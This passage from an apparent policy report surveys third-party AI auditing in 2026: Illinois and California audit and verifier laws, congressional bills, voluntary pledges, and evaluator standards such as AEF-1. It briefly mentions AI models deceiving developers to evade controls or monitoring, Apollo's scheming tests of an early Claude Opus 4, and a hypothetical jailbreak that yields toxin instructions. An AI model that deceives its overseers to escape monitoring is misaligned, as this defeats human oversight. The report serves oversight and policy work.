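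Illinois also requires something like a redaction statement, in which the company describes the "character and justification" of what it removed, as far as secrecy allows. But the company writes the description, not the auditor, and doesn't have to say whether the auditor's conclusions depend on the missing material. An auditor who disagreed might be unable to say so publicly, since the law lets the company impose confidentiality requirements.

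### Licensing the verifiers

Some states have tried to improve the supply of auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. California's SB 813, signed on September 9, 2026, creates a state designation for independent verification organisations. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for designation by January 1, 2028. At a minimum, the agency must consider whether applicants can assess risks, employ enough experts, manage conflicts of interest and reach conclusions free from the control of the company they assess. It will also write procedures for suspending a verifier for reasons such as misrepresentation or poor cybersecurity.

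Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), companies don't have to hire a verifier to develop or deploy AI. Verifiers may charge the companies they assess market-rate fees if the fees don't depend on the findings. Each year, verifiers must report their methods and any relevant changes in funding to the agency and the legislature, but they don't have to report their findings, so a bad assessment could stay between a verifier and its client.

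A company might still volunteer because an audit could help it in court. Under SB 813, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, though not conclusive. Connecticut went a little further in May 2026 with a pilot that, according to Kalkar and colleagues, lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five organisations to assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. Companies that pass can obtain "evidentiary support" for civil cases. This rewards careful companies for being checked, but it also gives every company a reason to look for the most lenient assessor. Ohio has a bill for a similar voluntary licence, and Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

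California's companion law, AB 1405, is mandatory for auditors. From January 1, 2029, only people on a state registry may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit, which SB 813 defines as an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An ordinary red-teaming contract probably wouldn't be covered, but an audit of whether a company followed its SB 53 framework could be. Auditors must provide information and pay a fee to register, and the public can report an auditor's misconduct.

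According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier draft would have barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The enacted law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while the audit is under way. An auditor could therefore write a lenient report and apply for a job at the company days later, although a more general ban on relationships that impair independence might cover a prior understanding between them.

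Going by the start dates, 2028 is more likely than 2027 to be the year of compulsory AI audits. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, had told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". The first Illinois audits will begin on the day by which California must have published its criteria for verifiers, and a year before California's registry has to open. Illinois companies may therefore have to choose their first auditors without much help from the criteria or the registry.

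### Proposals in Congress

No federal law requires outside tests. The proposals of 2026 differ mainly over whether private evaluators or government officials should do the testing.

Two early proposals relied on private organisations licensed by the federal government. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, would have had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license them to audit frontier models twice a year. Kalkar and colleagues note that it would also have protected these auditors from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Small evaluators might need some protection to take on the work, but this provision would also have protected careless auditors. The FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July, would have required very large developers to undergo similar checks every six months by organisations licensed by the Commerce Department.

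By early December Congress had three main proposals before it, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to evaluate models and block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so it is less clear what a model would have to do to pass. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a bad test result would have immediate consequences. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have invited in similar embedded teams, but companies could not ask the government evaluators to leave.

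A draft bill that Anthropic circulated would give outside testing less force. Its evaluators would not need a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), and the government would have to persuade a court before blocking a model. Kalkar and colleagues report that the government could act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", with the same thresholds the states use. The court requirement protects companies from arbitrary decisions. But few pre-release tests could show that a catastrophe was imminent, because testers usually find that a model has a dangerous ability, not that somebody is about to use it.

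A federal law could also replace some of the state rules. The June draft would have overridden some state AI laws, while the three December proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. Illinois will let a developer follow a designated federal law instead of the state's, but only if the federal law requires substantially equivalent third-party audits.

### Pledges without penalties

The voluntary pledges of 2026 start sooner than the laws but are much easier to break. Six companies have agreed under the White House accord to hire an external auditor by the end of December, a year before the Illinois audits begin. A company that misses the deadline will not be fined.

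The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, is even looser. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promise outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadline, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google and Meta joined the White House accord but not the Paris Call. A pledge can still have legal effects if a company copies it into its published framework, because California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

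### A grave flaw two weeks before release

Suppose that in 2028, after the Illinois audits have begun, a contracted tester finds a prompt that makes an unreleased model give usable instructions for making a toxin. The tester tells the company that day, two weeks before the planned release. Nobody has been hurt. The company is a large developer and has signed the European code.

| | Before release | At release | Later |
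|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No authority. The company must judge whether the risk is acceptable, and may not release the model if it isn't | The AI Office, through the report on the model | The AI Office, if the flaw leads to a serious incident; within ten days if it causes a death |
| California | No authority | The public, through a summary of the risk assessments and their results | The Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident" |
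| Illinois | No authority | The public, through a similar summary | The emergency management agency and the attorney general, within 72 hours of a critical safety incident; the auditor may see the finding at the yearly audit |

Nobody has to tell a regulator about the flaw while there is still time to delay the release. The reporting duties apply to incidents, and a flaw that nobody has exploited isn't one. Even a fatal poisoning carried out with help from a jailbroken model might not qualify in California or Illinois. Their definitions cover harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They also cover deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model, but the poisoning would involve neither.

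The answer changes if the model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring and this materially increases catastrophic risk. Both states count that as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. If the company discovered it two weeks before release, it would have to report it within three days in Illinois. In California it would have 15 days, so the deadline would fall the day after the release.

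But the states exempt deception from reporting if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Without this exemption, companies would have to report every successful test for scheming, and some might run fewer tests. Apollo's findings about the early version of Claude Opus 4 came from such tests, so they would not have triggered a report, though the same behaviour would have if an engineer had found it during ordinary work.

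All these duties fall on the company. A tester who thinks the company is hiding the flaw has little protection in Illinois, where the whistleblower rules cover only employees responsible for safety incidents. The EU protects testers somewhat better, because the AI Act extends whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, and the EU's general whistleblower rules include contractors. The tester would still need a breach to report, though, because finding a flaw before release does not count as one.

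The tester's strongest legal argument arises when the model is released. If the company knew about the prompt and published a summary that called the biological risk negligible, it may have made a misleading statement under either state's law. The attorney general could then seek a penalty, but would first have to learn of the finding, which the tester's contract may forbid the tester to mention. A duty to tell a regulator in confidence about any grave flaw still unfixed shortly before release would solve this problem without publishing anything useful to an attacker.

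### Whether outside tests should be compulsory

Companies can opt out of voluntary testing. xAI named no outside testers for Grok 4.1, and Anthropic was free to leave Britain's AI Security Institute out of its tests of Mythos 5.1. Competition also discourages testing, because a company that delays a model by a month for testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. A testing requirement for every company removes that disadvantage. Americans for Responsible Innovation also cites the expert report commissioned by California's governor, which warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and pointed to the way tobacco companies distorted public understanding of the evidence.

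Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans favoured compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if they slowed development. This public support helps to explain why bills have backing from both parties, but it is weak evidence of whether audits would work.

The most practical objection is that there are too few qualified evaluators. The pool overlaps with the companies' own staff, and Kalkar and colleagues report concern that a shared outlook could make it a "monoculture". If a law forced every developer to hire from this pool, some would end up with weak auditors. The usual answer is to delay the requirement, as in Illinois and in California's abandoned 2030 date. For Europe, Uuk instead proposes letting people move straight from an AI company to evaluating models for the Commission until August 2028, then excluding anyone with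 a conflicting tie in the previous 12 months. Both approaches depend on somebody training new evaluators in the meantime. A firm date helps, since a consultancy is more likely to hire and train people if it knows that developers will be legally required to hire evaluators. Illinois also limits demand by covering only the largest developers.

Box-ticking is a more serious objection to the Illinois law. An audit of whether a company keeps its promises is of little use if the promises are vague, and a company with a framework as vague as those that Stelling and colleagues marked down could pass every year. Yearly audits are also slow for an industry in which a company can release several new models between them. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to a specific version and use of a system, and would let evaluators conclude that they had too little evidence to judge. That option would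 discourage companies from withholding documents, because an auditor who couldn't see enough would not have to choose between a pass and a fail.

Industry could also capture a compulsory system by influencing the criteria or favouring agreeable auditors. California's working groups on standards for verifiers must include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the technology better than most officials, but they will help write the rules for the people who check their employers. The law balances them with AI safety experts, but it can't guarantee that the engineers and safety experts will have equal time or influence.

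This objection applies at least as strongly to current testing, where the company already picks the tester and sets most of the terms. It is a better argument against letting companies choose their auditors than against requiring audits. Illinois could address much of the objection by amending its law to let the state reject an unsuitable auditor and to give officials the full report.

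## Proposed standards for testers and audits

Laws on outside testing take effect late and cover few testers. Meanwhile, evaluators, researchers, companies and government institutes have written voluntary standards. These standards cover different parts of the process, from a tester's conflicts of interest to the wording of a benchmark prompt, so a tester could follow several at once.

### AEF-1

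Testers wrote their own standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on December 4, 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says METR staff contributed to the standard.

AEF-1 covers independence, access and transparency. Its rules on independence include these:

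- The company whose system is under test must not have "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator.
- The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest that are relevant to the evaluation.
- The evaluator must disclose any stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in it.
- The evaluator must state in a checklist whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the tested company or a direct competitor.

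METR included a completed checklist in its Frontier Risk Report, which saves readers from having to piece the answers together from the text.

In its September 2026 letter on embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum called on companies to let evaluators examine their models, training, deployment, oversight, safeguards and any serious incidents. It said each company should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements with each other or with its staff. It also said evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose their methods, findings, access and the broader terms of the evaluation.

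The supplier clauses that OpenAI published in 2025 make the agreement's terms secret and require approval before publication, so a tester who had signed them could not meet the Forum's conditions without OpenAI's permission. If enough evaluators insisted on those conditions, companies might have to drop such clauses.

Evaluators can also set their own terms. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, where it considers disclosure appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It corrects its errors publicly and forbids developers to train on its tests. It also gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't tune a model to particular tasks. But a company that dislikes one evaluator's rules can hire another, which is a good reason for a common minimum standard.

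### Objections to AEF-1

In his November 2026 essay on the Forum's members, Bak-Coleman anticipated the defences that wealthy donors have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles and that former company employees have sold theirs. He answered that the structure and how the public sees it matter more than individual intentions. People involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1, which he discussed in a second essay on December 3.

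In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines a man who co-founds an AI company, gives his shares to his sister when he leaves, and sets up an organisation that evaluates the company. Their father, whose charity funds the evaluator, is a potential investor in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary, with new shares. He also fears that a harsh report would end his invitations to test. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific prompt in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

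That claim is narrower than it sounds, because AEF-1 also has a general rule about disclosing potential conflicts. An evaluator who hid all this would clearly break that rule. But an evaluator with a milder conflict could decide that it wasn't relevant, and specific questions are meant to take that decision away from the person with the conflict.

**Recent employment.** Bak-Coleman is right that the checklist misses anyone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it, because it asks about people who "simultaneously" work there. By comparison, the journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. His first example is METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which recorded "No" for simultaneous employment although one evaluator had been in talks about a job there. METR did disclose the talks elsewhere in the assessment. A better example is a researcher who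 left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The AEF-1 checklist in that report does not mention the earlier job.

**Competitor control.** The ban on controlling an evaluator applies only to the company under test. OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator of Anthropic's models, though the evaluator would have to disclose any stake OpenAI held. This is a valid objection to the ban. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panelist with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

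Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI's training runs and took investment from Anthropic in April 2025. The investment doesn't by itself give Anthropic control of Goodfire, and he acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any. But OpenAI has an obvious interest in knowing about the stake before it gives Goodfire access.

An evaluator's sister owning shares in the company is a potential conflict under the general rule, even if the checklist doesn't mention sisters. Friends and former colleagues are harder to deal with. In a field this small, most evaluators probably know somebody at the company, and listing every friendship would make the few that matter hard to find. Asking about the shares and jobs of parents and siblings would be more manageable.

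**Future access.** The ban doesn't cover a tester's hope of being invited back, because that hope is neither organisational nor financial control. An evaluator could disclose it as a conflict, as METR has done, but nearly every invited tester has the same hope, so readers learn little from the disclosure. Someone other than the company would have to choose the tester, because better wording can't fix this problem.

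**Donors' stakes.** The ban on control doesn't apply to a donor who owns shares in an AI company either, because the donor is not the company. The general rule could cover the shares if the evaluator knew about them and thought them relevant. The Forum could remove this doubt by requiring evaluators to ask their largest donors about these shares and publish the answers.

Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 takes about 19 pages while medical journal editors need one, and that its 39 references leave out the large literature on conflicts of interest. The length comparison is a little unfair, since AEF-1 also covers access and transparency. The complaint about the references is stronger, because other fields have already written most of the questions missing from AEF-1.

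### Auditing the company as well as the model

AEF-1 sets conditions for a single evaluation. The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues describes a whole auditing profession, with accreditation and a body to supervise it.

They would audit the company as well as its models, because the danger also depends on the software and hardware around a model and on how the company manages it. A model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. The hacking incidents of 2026 fit this argument, because no test of a Claude model could have revealed that Anthropic reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts.

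The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor would check the company's claims, then compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

Since audits vary in depth, the proposal grades them by AI Assurance Level, or AAL.

| Level | Evidence | What the auditor can conclude | Recommended use |
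|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | A starting point for all frontier AI; the peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | More about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Evidence that lets the auditor take much less for granted | Conclusions about all relevant systems, processes and risks; at AAL-4, that the company has not deceived the auditor in any important way | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |

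Suppose a company claims that a safety committee approves every internal use of a new model. At AAL-1, an auditor might compare the company's list of uses with the committee's minutes. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview engineers and examine records of computing power to look for uses missing from the list. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to consider that those records might be forged.

The audits possible today therefore depend partly on the company's honesty. They should catch carelessness and exaggeration, which are probably more common than elaborate fraud, but a customer would need to know the audit's level before relying on the result.

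Under the proposal, standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. Auditors would choose their own methods and could widen the scope if they found something worrying. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board and executives, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report. The public might get a summary or a redacted version. Sending the full report to the board would help with the problem Nathan Labenz ran into at OpenAI.

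Many of the co-authors work at organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical difficulties better than most people, but they would also benefit from demand for audits.

These principles would still have to be turned into a contract. GovAI's September 2026 paper on embedded assessments recommends that the agreement cover access, the handling of secrets, the evaluator's independence and legal protection. It suggests rotating evaluators to keep them from becoming too familiar with a company, and mentions escrow, in which a neutral party keeps the evaluator's notes. Escrow could be especially useful for embedded evaluators because they often work on the company's own devices. GovAI warns that too much company control over notes and records could undermine an assessment.

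### The companies' view

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' industry body, takes a more cautious approach. Its August 2025 report describes how member companies use outside assessors "where appropriate", and presents this as current practice, not as a set of standards. It divides the work into three types:

- **Confirmation:** the assessor repeats the company's tests, reviews its methods, or checks whether the evidence supports its conclusions.
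- **Robustness:** the assessor applies different methods, which may include attacks on the safeguards.
- **Supplementation:** the assessor provides expertise or staff that the company lacks.

These labels would be useful in companies' system cards. For example, Meta got outside help with biological experiments for Muse Spark, and "supplementation" describes that help better than "third-party testing" does.

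The report is most helpful on confirming results. The Frontier Model Forum suggests repeating tests whose results are surprising or close to a danger threshold, because a second team may find coding errors, biased scoring or results that change with small differences in the prompt. Reviewers who check a company's reasoning can notice when the company has treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But they only read how a safeguard is supposed to work, and may learn little about how it performs under attack.

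Under this approach, the developer decides when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they look. The Frontier Model Forum's reasons are that few organisations can do the work rigorously and securely, and that the tests have no agreed technical standards. Both points were fair in 2025, but neither is a reason to let the developer decide when an outside assessment is needed. The developer could decide against one for the model that worries outsiders most.

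Some members have since gone further. In October 2026 Anthropic published its own criteria for evaluators. Under these criteria, evaluators need expertise in how tests can go wrong and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Any embedded evaluator would struggle to meet a strict reading of "operationally", because the company provides the evaluator's access and often their equipment.

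### Guidance from government institutes

Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union have written guidance for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is the first best practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI announced it in July 2026 at a network event in Seoul.

The evaluator should first write down the purpose of the test and exactly what it should measure. They should then choose an existing benchmark that is neither too easy nor too hard, and whose questions the model is unlikely to have seen in training. The evaluator must score every model the same way but may adjust the prompts to get each model's best performance, recording every change and its effect. If software marks the answers, people should mark a representative sample as well.

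The record of changes would be useful when a model scores just below a danger threshold. A reader could see how many approaches the evaluator had tried and whether the score was still rising when time ran out.

But the guidance leaves out red teaming, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. Apollo's tests for scheming and AISI's attacks on OpenAI's safeguards would fall outside it. The network chose to cover automated benchmarks because new evaluators are likely to start with them, so the document is better suited to training newcomers than to judging the most important pre-release tests.

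AISI reported that the network of institutes had not settled what evaluators should publish or how flexible report templates should be. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends maximum transparency by default, with enough detail for others to judge the evaluation and, where feasible, repeat it. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has a similar purpose.

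Even a tester with no conflicts of interest can depend on others for the means to test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines Kenya's part in a joint exercise on AI agents. The exercise gave Kenya access, but the public record doesn't show how long Kenya had it or whether Kenya could renew it. The paper recommends that every participant receive models and computing power directly, under written terms that last several years. Otherwise a participant may not be able to repeat its own test once the exercise ends.

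### Systems in use

Kalkar and colleagues see an emerging consensus on the conditions evaluators need, citing AEF-1. They object that current plans focus on catastrophic risks and on the model, and neglect the systems people actually use.

The same model can screen job applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the screening needs an outside check. A test of the model before release can't show whether the screening is fair, because that also depends on the employer's instructions, the applicants' data and whether a person reviews the rejections. The employer often can't run a proper check either, because the developer holds the necessary information.

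Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a specific version and use, so a favourable finding about one hospital's system would not automatically apply to another hospital with different patients. Checks would continue after deployment, using reports of incidents and real-world use.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* similarly warned in September 2026 that a badly built assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The centre is itself a member of the AI Evaluator Forum.

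The objection fits the Frontier Model Forum's report best, because it covers severe harms from the most advanced models. It fits Brundage and colleagues less well, because they include ordinary errors and self-harm among their risks, but they too would audit developers and not the hospitals or employers that use the models. AEF-1's independence rules could apply equally well to a test of a hiring system.

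There is still a good case for starting with the model. A dangerous ability in a model can affect everyone who later builds on it, so one test before release may protect many people. Checking every use separately would also require far more evaluators than exist. Kalkar and colleagues partly address this shortage by reserving outside checks for high-risk uses and accepting internal tests or existing industry rules for the rest.

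### What the proposals leave open

Most ideas for enforcing these standards would put pressure on testers. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could take away a careless auditor's accreditation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and help fund them. Neither accreditation system would punish a company that ignored a careful auditor's warning. Government purchasing could put more pressure on companies, because under the auditing proposal, a company that refused an audit might lose public contracts in areas such as health and defence.

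The table compares the four main proposals, and the last column lists what none of them can settle while they remain voluntary.

| Step | AEF-1 and the Forum's 2026 letter | Frontier AI auditing | Frontier Model Forum | Government network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester selection | No control by the tested company; disclosure of conflicts | Accredited experts on standard terms | The developer chooses | Not covered | A company can turn away any tester |
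| Access | The letter includes training, deployment and safeguards | Deeper access at higher assurance levels | Depends on the type of assessment | Not covered | A company can refuse a request |
| Time | Kalkar and colleagues cite AEF-1 on very short deadlines | Periodic reviews, reviews after major changes, and continuous monitoring | The developer chooses when | Weigh thoroughness against cost | The company sets the launch date |
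| Publication | Disclosure of conflicts; the letter adds editorial control and openness about terms | A standard report, with a summary or redacted version for outsiders | No prescribed standard | State the purpose and record changes to the test | A contract can still forbid publication |
| Company response | The letter wants evaluators to report disagreements with staff | The full report goes to the board and executives | Recommendations should inform the developer's decisions | Not covered | No company has to answer a finding or delay a release |
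| Enforcement | A published checklist | Loss of accreditation; conditions on public contracts | None | None | Nobody can yet penalise a company for ignoring the standards |
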